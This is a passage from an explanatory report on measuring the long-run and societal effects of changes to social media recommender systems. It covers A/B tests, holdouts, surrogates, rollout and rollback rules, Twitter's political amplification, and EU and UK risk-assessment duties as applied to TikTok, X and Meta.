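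Other effects grow over time. Between 2014 and 2016, the music service Pandora split almost 35 million listeners into groups that received different numbers of advertisements, and kept them in those groups for 21 months. In *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising*, Goli, Huang and colleagues (2024) found that a 1% increase in advertisements reduced listening by about 0.02% at first and 0.07% by the end. The effect took 12 to 15 months to stabilise, so a test of a month or two could have understated it by a factor of three.

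Only about 18% of the final decline came from people listening for less time on the days they used Pandora. The rest came from people listening on fewer days or not at all. A test that measured only minutes per day of use would have missed most of the harm. In a second Pandora experiment, reported in *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues*, the effect on listening again took more than a year to stabilise, while the effect on subscriptions took less than six months. Different outcomes may therefore need different waiting periods.

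*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarises a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. Participants estimated that when a social media platform changes its ranking, the effect on daily users takes about a month to reach half its long-run size. If the remaining gap keeps halving every month, a two-week test captures about 29% of the long-run effect and a six-month test about 98%.

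Workshop participants thought that effects seldom change direction over time. A study of 200 tests at Netflix found that decisions made after two weeks would have matched those made after two months 95% of the time. This is reassuring for ordinary product decisions, but the study covered business outcomes over two months, not political attitudes over years. The main exceptions included changes to content quality, such as demoting clickbait, which are among the changes most relevant to societal effects.

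A recommender's learning can also prolong an effect. In spring 2022, a large Chinese short-video platform promoted videos in which celebrities told people to go to bed. For one week, it gave these videos a higher ranking score between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random 10% of users, until each user had received one. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. The campaign increased late-night use by 14.75% and total use by 2.18%, and the increase in use lasted for weeks after it ended.

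Luo and colleagues attribute this to the recommender detecting demand for celebrity content that it had previously undersupplied. Users responded to the reminders, and the system learned from those responses to recommend more related videos. A company that stopped measuring when the campaign ended would have missed the later effect. Counting how many people watched a reminder would also not have shown that the campaign was working against its purpose.

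The effects of a temporary change do not always last. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (2020) reports that the effects of a Spotify trial of personalised podcast recommendations shrank quickly once the trial ended. Spotify also briefly removed the section that displayed those recommendations, so lower exposure may explain part of the decline.

### Predicting long-run effects from short tests

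Companies often use a surrogate, a short-run measure that stands in for a long-run outcome. The simplest surrogate is the short-run effect on the same measure. If past changes had three times as much effect after six months as after one week, a fall of 0.1% after one week would predict a fall of 0.3% after six months. Sigerson and colleagues report that more complicated surrogates are often no better.

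A company can also use past experiments to learn how early results relate to long-run effects. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) proposes a method that estimates a new test's long-run effect from its early results and the full course of earlier tests. This depends on the new change resembling the old ones, so a rule learned from notifications may not apply to ranking. A team can also exploit a surrogate, the early measure used to predict a later one. If activity on day seven predicts activity on day 60, sending everyone a notification on day seven will raise activity that day without necessarily raising it on day 60.

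Random noise can also create a false relationship between early and late effects. Sigerson and colleagues suggest checking for this by shuffling past users between fake treatment and control groups. The shuffled groups have no real treatment effects, but those that happen to contain more active people score higher on both the early and late measures. A company can avoid this error by splitting each past experiment in two, then taking the early effects from one half and the late effects from the other.

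Another approach compares users who have been exposed to a change for different lengths of time. For example, a company can compare users who have seen more advertisements for weeks with users who started seeing them that day. Both groups see the same kind of page, so a difference in clicks suggests that the first group has learned to ignore advertisements. *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects and Lifetime Value in A/B Testing* (2026) warns that looking only at active users can hide the harm if some users have already left.

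Surrogates are hard to use for polarization or well-being because a company first needs long experiments that measured these outcomes. Some of those experiments must also have tested harmful changes, but companies usually stop obviously bad tests early. Surrogates may therefore be least reliable for harmful changes, where they are most needed.

### Holdouts and political amplification on Twitter

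A holdout can measure effects that build up after launch, but it does not measure spillovers. Suppose 99% of users have the ranking that reduces angry posts and 1% keep the old one. Both groups see their friends' posts improve by 5.94 points, so the difference between the groups is still 4 points. According to Cunningham and colleagues, platforms' long-term experiments with chronological feeds measured effects on viewers but not on creators or other users.

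When Twitter introduced its personalised feed in 2016, it kept a random 1% of users on a chronological one. Huszár, Hardt and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, compared them with a sample of users who had the personalised feed. They analysed tweets by legislators in seven countries from April to August 2020, and calculated

amplification = (share of personalised group reached ÷ share of chronological group reached) − 1

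If a party's tweets reached 3% of one group and 1.5% of the other, their amplification was 100%.

In six of the seven countries, the algorithm amplified the largest mainstream right-wing party more than its left-wing counterpart. In Canada the figures were 167% for the Conservatives and 43% for the Liberals, and in the UK they were 176% for the Conservatives and 112% for Labour. The difference in Germany was not statistically significant. The algorithm generally amplified far-left and far-right parties less than moderate ones.

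The researchers found no association between party and amplification for individual politicians. Differences in audience overlap can explain this. Suppose two politicians from the same party each reach 1% of the chronological group and 2% of the personalised group, an amplification of 100%. If they reach the same people in the first group but different people in the second, their party reaches 1% of the first group and 4% of the second, an amplification of 300%. The right-wing advantage therefore concerns parties' combined reach and does not mean that the algorithm boosted each conservative politician more.

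The comparison is strong evidence about whose tweets the feed distributed, but it does not explain why. Politicians had four years to adapt to the algorithm, so differences in how parties wrote tweets could have contributed. Twitter also used the experiment to improve the personalised feed, so people with that feed did not receive one fixed version. Tweets they shared also reached the chronological group, which Huszár and colleagues expected to make their estimates too low.

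Later audits suggest that amplification depends on who is reading. *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* found that Twitter's algorithm increased the exposure of far-left accounts by 21.8% among far-left participants who followed them. The estimate came from 51 people and had a wide margin of error (5.0% to 42.6%). *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* found that the tweets the algorithm selected were 0.24 standard deviations more partisan than those in a chronological feed.

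### Effects that no feasible trial isolates

A national party chooses its strategy with the whole electorate, its rivals and the next election in mind. Randomising users, clusters or towns changes the party's incentive for only part of its audience. Switching the whole country back and forth between rankings would not help, because a party cannot rebuild its campaign every month. News markets have the same problem, because a newspaper that closes under one ranking will not reopen when the platform restores the old one.

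Randomising countries would preserve these responses, but there are too few comparable countries. With six, there are 20 ways to choose which three get the new ranking. Even if those three had the three largest increases in negative campaigning, chance alone would produce this result one time in 20. Publishers and political movements also operate across borders, so the new ranking might affect the other three countries too.

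No feasible trial can therefore isolate a ranking's effect on party strategy, the survival of news organisations or national norms of debate. A company can measure parts of the process before release, such as how much more reach a party gains from attacking an opponent than from explaining a policy. It can also launch in different countries at different times and check whether parties' messages change soon after each launch. Elections and scandals also affect those messages, so the cause of any change would still be uncertain.

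## Deciding on release and meeting legal duties

When a company decides whether to launch a change, it doesn't yet know all the effects. Until recently, it could decide for itself how much evidence to require and how much harm to accept. The European Union and the United Kingdom now require large platforms to assess some changes before launch.

### Trading engagement against harm

Suppose the company in the earlier example tests comment weights of 3, 4 and 5 against the current weight of 2. One way to choose is to set a price on harm, meaning the gain in sessions (in percent) that the company demands for each extra percentage point of users who leave the app angry:

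net value = gain in sessions − price × rise in angry users

| Comment weight | Gain in sessions | Rise in angry users, in points (95% interval) | Net value at a price of 0.2 | Net value at a price of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.10% | 0.05 (−0.25 to 0.35) | 0.09 | 0.075 |
| 4 | 0.22% | 0.15 (−0.15 to 0.45) | 0.19 | 0.145 |
| 5 | 0.30% | 0.40 (0.10 to 0.70) | 0.22 | 0.10 |

At a price of 0.2 the company would launch a weight of 5, and at 0.5 it would launch a weight of 4. Above a price of 2 it would launch none of the weights. The test results are the same in each case, so the choice depends on a value judgement that someone at the company has to make. The company's decision implies a price even if nobody states one.

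If the company relies only on an exchange rate between sessions and anger, a large enough gain in sessions can justify any amount of anger. A guardrail metric prevents this. The company had decided to cancel the launch unless it could rule out a rise in anger of more than half a point. This excludes a weight of 5, which could raise anger by as much as 0.70 points. The company could then use the exchange rate to choose between weights of 3 and 4.

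Guardrails apply to one change at a time, so they can allow small harms to add up. If ten changes in a year each raise the share of angry users by 0.15 points, each could pass, but the total rise would be 1.5 points, three times the limit. The company can also set a yearly limit and check it with a holdout group that receives none of the changes, although this check will miss any anger that spreads between users.

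Guardrails on engagement can also make a harmful change hard to reverse. If the company launches a weight of 5 and later discovers the harm, going back to 2 will lose it 0.30% of sessions, and a rule against losing sessions would block the repair. Facebook's staff ran into this problem when they tried to fix the 2018 ranking change. Applying the same trade-off between sessions and harm to both launches and repairs would remove the bias towards whatever is already in place.

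Reviewers who can block a launch and do not share the product team's target are better placed to apply the rule than the team itself. A team with a yearly target for user sessions has a reason to read an ambiguous result as harmless, or to refuse a protective feature, as Motyl alleged the Reels teams at Meta did.

### Facebook's "bad for the world" trial

In November 2020 the New York Times described a Facebook experiment in which the company faced this trade-off. Facebook had asked users whether posts were "good for the world" or "bad for the world", and found that users were more likely to judge a post bad if it had a large audience. A team trained a model to predict which posts users would call bad for the world, and used it to demote those posts in the News Feed.

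In early tests, the demotion reduced the visibility of objectionable posts, but people also opened Facebook less often. An internal summary called the results good except for the fall in sessions, which led the team to try a second version in which the model demoted a larger set of posts, but less strongly. This left more of the objectionable posts in people's feeds than the first version had, but sessions and time spent did not fall, and Facebook approved it.

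The approved version was still better than no demotion. But the choice implies that Facebook valued the sessions it would have lost more than the additional reduction in bad posts. The newspaper's account does not give the size of either effect, so outsiders cannot work out how many more bad posts Facebook accepted to keep those sessions.

Facebook may also have misjudged its commercial interest. When YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos, watch time fell at first but overtook the holdout group's within three months. If Facebook's test lasted only a few weeks, it could have recorded the early loss and missed a later recovery. A longer test of the stronger demotion on a small group would have shown whether the loss was temporary, at little cost.

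### Rollout and rollback

A staged rollout can catch harms that are too rare for an A/B test to detect reliably. If a change causes a serious problem for one user in 100,000, a test group of 100,000 people has a 37% chance of containing no cases. A stage that reaches 1 million people would contain about ten. The company needs a way to recognise those cases, such as a reporting channel whose staff know which version each user had.

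Before the rollout starts, the company should write down the conditions under which it would roll the change back. Each condition specifies a measure, a limit, the time allowed for a decision and the person who can act. For the comment weight, the condition might be a rise of 0.2 percentage points, in any country or age group, in the share of users who report bullying. An engineer on duty would then have the authority to restore the old weight the same day.

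Checking a rollout more often raises the chance of a false alarm. If a company checks a harmless change five times at even intervals, using the usual 95% standard, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14%. With ten checks it is about 19%. The company can require stronger evidence at each check. It can also accept some false alarms, since pausing a rollout for a week usually does much less damage than letting a real harm reach everyone.

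Restoring the old ranking formula does not restore the old feeds, because users may still follow accounts they added during the rollout, and the models have been trained on data from it. A complete rollback has to address both, for example by retraining the models without that data.

### Meta's automated risk reviews

Large companies also review planned changes for risk before any live test. In May 2025 NPR reported, based on internal documents, that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its reviews of risks to privacy and society, which staff had mostly carried out until then. A product team would fill in a questionnaire about its project and usually receive an immediate decision, with a list of risks identified by AI and requirements to meet before launch. The documents showed that Meta was also considering automating reviews in sensitive areas, such as risks to young people and the spread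 of false or violent content.

Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions and people would still assess new or complex problems. Former employees told NPR that faster launches with less scrutiny would create more risk. Meta's case for triage is reasonable because a platform that changes its recommenders hundreds of times a year cannot give each change weeks of expert attention, and an automated reviewer can apply its criteria to every project without the effects of fatigue.

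The system's safety depends on how well it identifies changes that need human review, and ordinary spot checks are a poor test of this. Suppose the system automatically approves 900 changes, four of which are dangerous. If staff recheck a random 5% of the approvals, there is an 81% chance that they miss all four. A stronger test would be to give the system the pre-launch descriptions of past changes that turned out badly and count how many it sends to a human.

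Facebook's 2018 change would be hard to review because its makers sincerely described it as a way to strengthen bonds between friends. A reviewer who relies on the product team's description will miss the same problems the team missed. The reviewer would learn more by asking what the change rewards, and whether anyone has measured the posts it moves up, than by asking about its purpose.

### The EU's duty to assess risks

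The EU's Digital Services Act places its strictest duties on very large online platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 34 requires them to identify and analyse systemic risks that arise from the design, functioning or use of their services. The risks fall into four groups: illegal content; harm to fundamental rights; harm to public debate, elections or public security; and harm connected with gender-based violence, public health, minors, or people's physical and mental well-being. Platforms must consider how their recommender systems affect each group of risks.

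Platforms must assess the risks every year, and also before they deploy any function "likely to have a critical impact" on them (Lacourt, 2024, *European Commission opens proceedings against TikTok*). The second requirement is the Act's closest equivalent to a duty to test before release. The Act does not define a critical impact, so the platform makes the first judgement about whether a change qualifies. A switch to a new kind of recommender probably would, but a small increase in one weight probably would not, so a long series of small increases could escape assessment until the next annual report.

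Article 35 requires platforms to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks. Its list of possible measures includes testing and adapting recommender systems. Neither Article 34 nor Article 35 prescribes a method, a sample size or a limit on harm. A company could comply with an A/B test, an audit with scripted accounts or an expert's written analysis, if the result is adequate. Independent auditors check compliance every year, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

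### TikTok Lite

In April 2024, the Commission enforced the duty to assess before launch for the first time. TikTok had released a new app, TikTok Lite, in France and Spain. Its rewards programme gave adult users points for watching videos, liking them, following creators and inviting friends. They could exchange these points for Amazon vouchers, PayPal gift cards or TikTok's own coins.

On 17 April the Commission gave TikTok 24 hours to hand over its risk assessment. Lacourt recounts that TikTok did not supply one, even after the Commission extended the deadline. On 22 April the Commission opened formal proceedings and threatened to suspend the rewards programme. It was concerned that the rewards could be addictive, especially for children, because it suspected that TikTok had no effective way to check users' ages. TikTok suspended the programme two days later.

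In August TikTok promised to withdraw the programme from the EU permanently and not to replace it with anything similar. The European Commission's *TikTok commits to permanently withdraw TikTok Lite Rewards programme from the EU* (2024) reports that the promises became legally binding and that the case, which took 105 days, was the first to be closed under the Act.

The case ended without a decision on whether TikTok had broken the law or any published measurement of whether the rewards made people use the app compulsively. The Commission could act fast because it only had to ask for a document that should already have existed. The duty to assess before launch is therefore easy to enforce against a company that has done no assessment, but much harder to enforce against one that submits a weak assessment.

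### The preliminary findings on TikTok's "rabbit holes"

On 6 November 2026 the European Commission announced preliminary findings that TikTok's main feed breaches the Act (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*). The findings concern "rabbit holes", in which the recommender responds to a user's interest in a subject by showing more and more of it. The Commission considers this harmful when the subject is, for example, sadness, isolation or body image. It provisionally concluded that TikTok had not adequately assessed or effectively reduced the risk.

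Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* that officials said they knew of no earlier enforcement action anywhere against a large platform's engagement-based recommender. They had spent two and a half years building their methods, obtained internal documents and data, and analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design. They chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules, to examine repetition rather than content removal. One official said the tests had not required access to the exact algorithm.

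TikTok's main safeguard is "dispersion", which breaks up series of similar videos. The Commission judged it ineffective, and found that refreshing the feed helped only briefly and that tapping "not interested" stopped working after a while. It wants TikTok to rely more on what users say they want to see and less on signals such as how long they watch.

TikTok rejects the findings. A representative told the news service MLex that the Commission had made "a series of statements that are fundamentally inaccurate" (Dittmer, 2026, *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media*). The company says it has a strong record of protecting users and gives them direct control over their feeds. It can now examine the evidence and reply before the Commission makes a final decision.

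TikTok's own risk report supports part of the Commission's case. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) analyses the 2025 edition, in which TikTok acknowledges that repeated viewing of "Concentrated Content" can harm well-being even when every video complies with the rules. TikTok rated the wider category of online engagement risks as medium-high before its safeguards and medium after them. That category also includes extended use, social comparison and dangerous challenges, and the ratings combine minors and adults, so they do not show how TikTok assessed repetition for either group.

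TikTok justified the lower rating by citing removals of videos that broke its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. But dispersion applies to videos that do not break the rules. Isola points out that readers cannot tell from removal figures whether a user still receives a fifth video on the same theme. Suppose 40 of the 100 videos a teenager sees in a day are about dieting and one of the 40 breaks a rule. TikTok could remove that one, report complete success and leave the other 39 in the feed. TikTok also does not state in the report how much repetition it tolerates, and it measures the tools offered to users by how many people adopt them, not by how they change people's feeds.

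A suitable test would randomly assign users to different strengths of dispersion and count how often each group receives, say, five videos on one sensitive theme within twenty videos. TikTok has been able to run such a test, because in 2021 it kept a holdout group without its safeguard against repetition.

The Commission's evidence also has limits. Outside researchers cannot check its testing methods, because the Commission keeps them secret to stop platforms from preparing for them. If it relied on artificial accounts, those accounts could not show how many people fall into rabbit holes, although TikTok's internal data may have filled that gap. The Commission's proposed remedy is also a large change to a recommender, with its own effects. For example, when Facebook and Instagram switched people to chronological feeds in 2020, the share of posts from untrustworthy sources rose. TikTok should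 test a feed without watch time as carefully as any other release.

The European Commission had already issued preliminary findings against TikTok in February 2026, on infinite scroll and other features it considers addictive, and in July, on the protection of minors' accounts. In February, it also called on TikTok to adapt its recommender. TikTok called the February findings a "categorically false and entirely meritless depiction of our platform" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*).

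### X's recommender and Grok

The Commission has been investigating X's recommender since December 2023. In January 2026 it extended the investigation to cover X's switch to a recommender based on Grok, the AI model built by X's sister company xAI, according to CGTN's *EU investigates Grok and X's recommender systems* (2026). The Commission is examining whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks, and has not yet reached a finding. X's €120 million fine in December 2025 was for breaching transparency rules, as Crowdfund Insider's *Grok Targeted by EU for Possible DSA Transgressions* (2026) notes.

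On the same day, the Commission opened a separate case about Grok's features on X, after users had prompted the chatbot to undress people, including children, in photographs. The Commission is examining whether X submitted a risk assessment before it rolled out features with a critical impact, according to ICT Business' *EC Launches Probe Into X Over Grok Issues*. TikTok failed to meet the same duty with TikTok Lite.

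In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) writes that X had published three annual risk reports and that none of them assessed Grok. She argues that X had to include Grok because it is either part of X or a related system. One of the reports classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle concludes that self-assessment cannot work if platforms are free to choose which services to leave out, and she wants the Commission to define what counts as a related system. The case was still undecided in early December 2026.

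The same problem of scope could arise with a recommender. A company might assess its main feed carefully but leave out the separate models that suggest accounts to follow or select notifications, even though these also influence what people see.

### What the risk reports disclose

Platforms must publish their risk assessments and audits, and most of the 2026 reports appeared towards the end of the year. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, built a searchable library of the documents and compared 12 services on the Commission's guidelines on protecting minors, age checks, generative AI, and scams, but not on testing before launch. The two journalists caution that the reports show only how companies perform against the risks they have named, not whether they are keeping users safe.

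The reports include some figures, such as the 75.7 million videos that TikTok labelled as AI-generated in the year to March 2026. But a count of actions taken, like the count of removals, doesn't show how much the platform missed. X acknowledges in its 2026 report that AI features can make fake intimate images easier to produce, but it mostly treats these images as made elsewhere.

To judge a company's testing, an outsider would need a list of the changes it considered critical, the measures and limits it set beforehand, the results for minors and other vulnerable groups, and the reasons for each launch. According to Isola's analysis, TikTok's 2025 report gives little information even about the sequences of videos its current feed produces. Companies may give regulators more than they publish, and they have some reason to keep details from spammers and competitors, but they could publish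 the size of a measured effect without revealing how the ranking works.

### The UK's rules

The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 requires risk assessments for a broader range of changes than EU law does. A service must carry out a further assessment of the risk from illegal content "before making any significant change to any aspect of a service's design or operation". Services that children are likely to use must do the same for risks to children. The assessment must cover the effects of the proposed change, so an old annual report is not enough. As in the EU, the company makes the first judgement about which changes are significant.

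Ofcom, the communications regulator, also has a measure specifically on recommender tests in its code of practice on illegal content, which took effect in March 2025. The measure applies to services that test changes to their content recommenders on live users and have a medium or high risk of at least two of the kinds of illegal harm Ofcom lists. During these tests, they should collect safety metrics to assess whether the change is likely to increase users' exposure to illegal content. A service that follows the code counts as complying with the related duties, but it may meet them another way.

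This puts safety metrics in the same experiment as engagement metrics, so the people deciding on the launch can compare them. It takes little extra work, since the test is running anyway. But the safety metrics cover only illegal content. They might not change if a higher comment weight promoted lawful insults, or if a new model filled teenagers' feeds with lawful dieting videos. Ofcom's separate code for children covers some legal material, including content that promotes eating disorders, and asks services to keep it out of children's feeds.

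The measure also does not require anyone to run a test, so a company could avoid it by launching changes untested. That is unlikely on a large platform, where engineers depend on live experiments to tune the ranking, but a smaller service might find it easier not to test.

### Paperwork and burden

Critics of these duties fear that companies will produce documents instead of safer products, and the Commission's investigations provide some support for this concern. On 3 December 2026, it issued preliminary findings that Meta had failed to protect Facebook and Instagram users from scam advertisements. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) describes a risk that Meta had identified in its first four annual reports and that remained largely unchanged throughout. Meta can still contest the findings, but if they stand, four rounds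 of assessment did not lead to adequate protection.

Dittmer, drawing on Amnesty International's research on TikTok, argues that the Act is weak from the outset because regulators depend on platforms' own reports and must then prove them inadequate, without first having set clear standards. She wants binding design standards that companies must prove they meet. The Commission has moved some way in this direction with its proposed KIDS Act, introduced in September 2026, which would bar platforms from choosing what a child sees based on engagement alone. Martin reports that, according to officials, the TikTok investigation directly inspired this provision.

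Fixed design standards would be easier to enforce but could keep a mistaken remedy in place. A feed built on stated preferences may reduce one harm and increase another, as Milli and colleagues found in their audit of Twitter. Regulators could instead set a standard for evidence, requiring a company to state the outcome it will measure, the sample size and the limit before a test and to report the result, while leaving the recommender's design to the company.

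Even so, the existing duties have some force. TikTok suspended its rewards programme a week after the Commission first asked for an assessment. Auditors also sometimes reject a company's reasoning. Scott and Jahangir report that FTI Consulting rated Pornhub non-compliant on the protection of minors for the second year in a row. And Article 35 requires measures to be effective, which gave the Commission grounds to test TikTok's safeguards itself rather than accept the company's account of them. However, that work took two and a half years. TikTok updated its algorithm almost weekly when one of its former engineers worked on it, so an investigation of this length will always concern a version that many users no longer have.

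The complaint about burden is strongest if every change needs a full trial. Detecting an effect of 0.05 SD on well-being takes about 6,300 respondents in each of two groups, so a platform making 300 changes a year would have to collect nearly 3.8 million survey answers. The EU and the UK require assessment before launch only for critical or significant changes. A company can also screen changes with little effort by replaying the new ranking on recent logs and measuring how much the top of each feed changes and for whom. It can then reserve full trials for large shifts or sensitive groups.

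Testing also carries a risk for the company, because any evidence of harm it collects can be used against it. Facebook's internal memos became the basis of congressional hearings, and New York's attorney general is using TikTok's own documents in court. A company might conclude that it is safer not to measure. A legal duty to collect safety metrics weakens this incentive, because failing to collect them is then a breach in itself. Regulators could weaken it further by treating a company that finds a harm and delays its launch more leniently than one that never looked.
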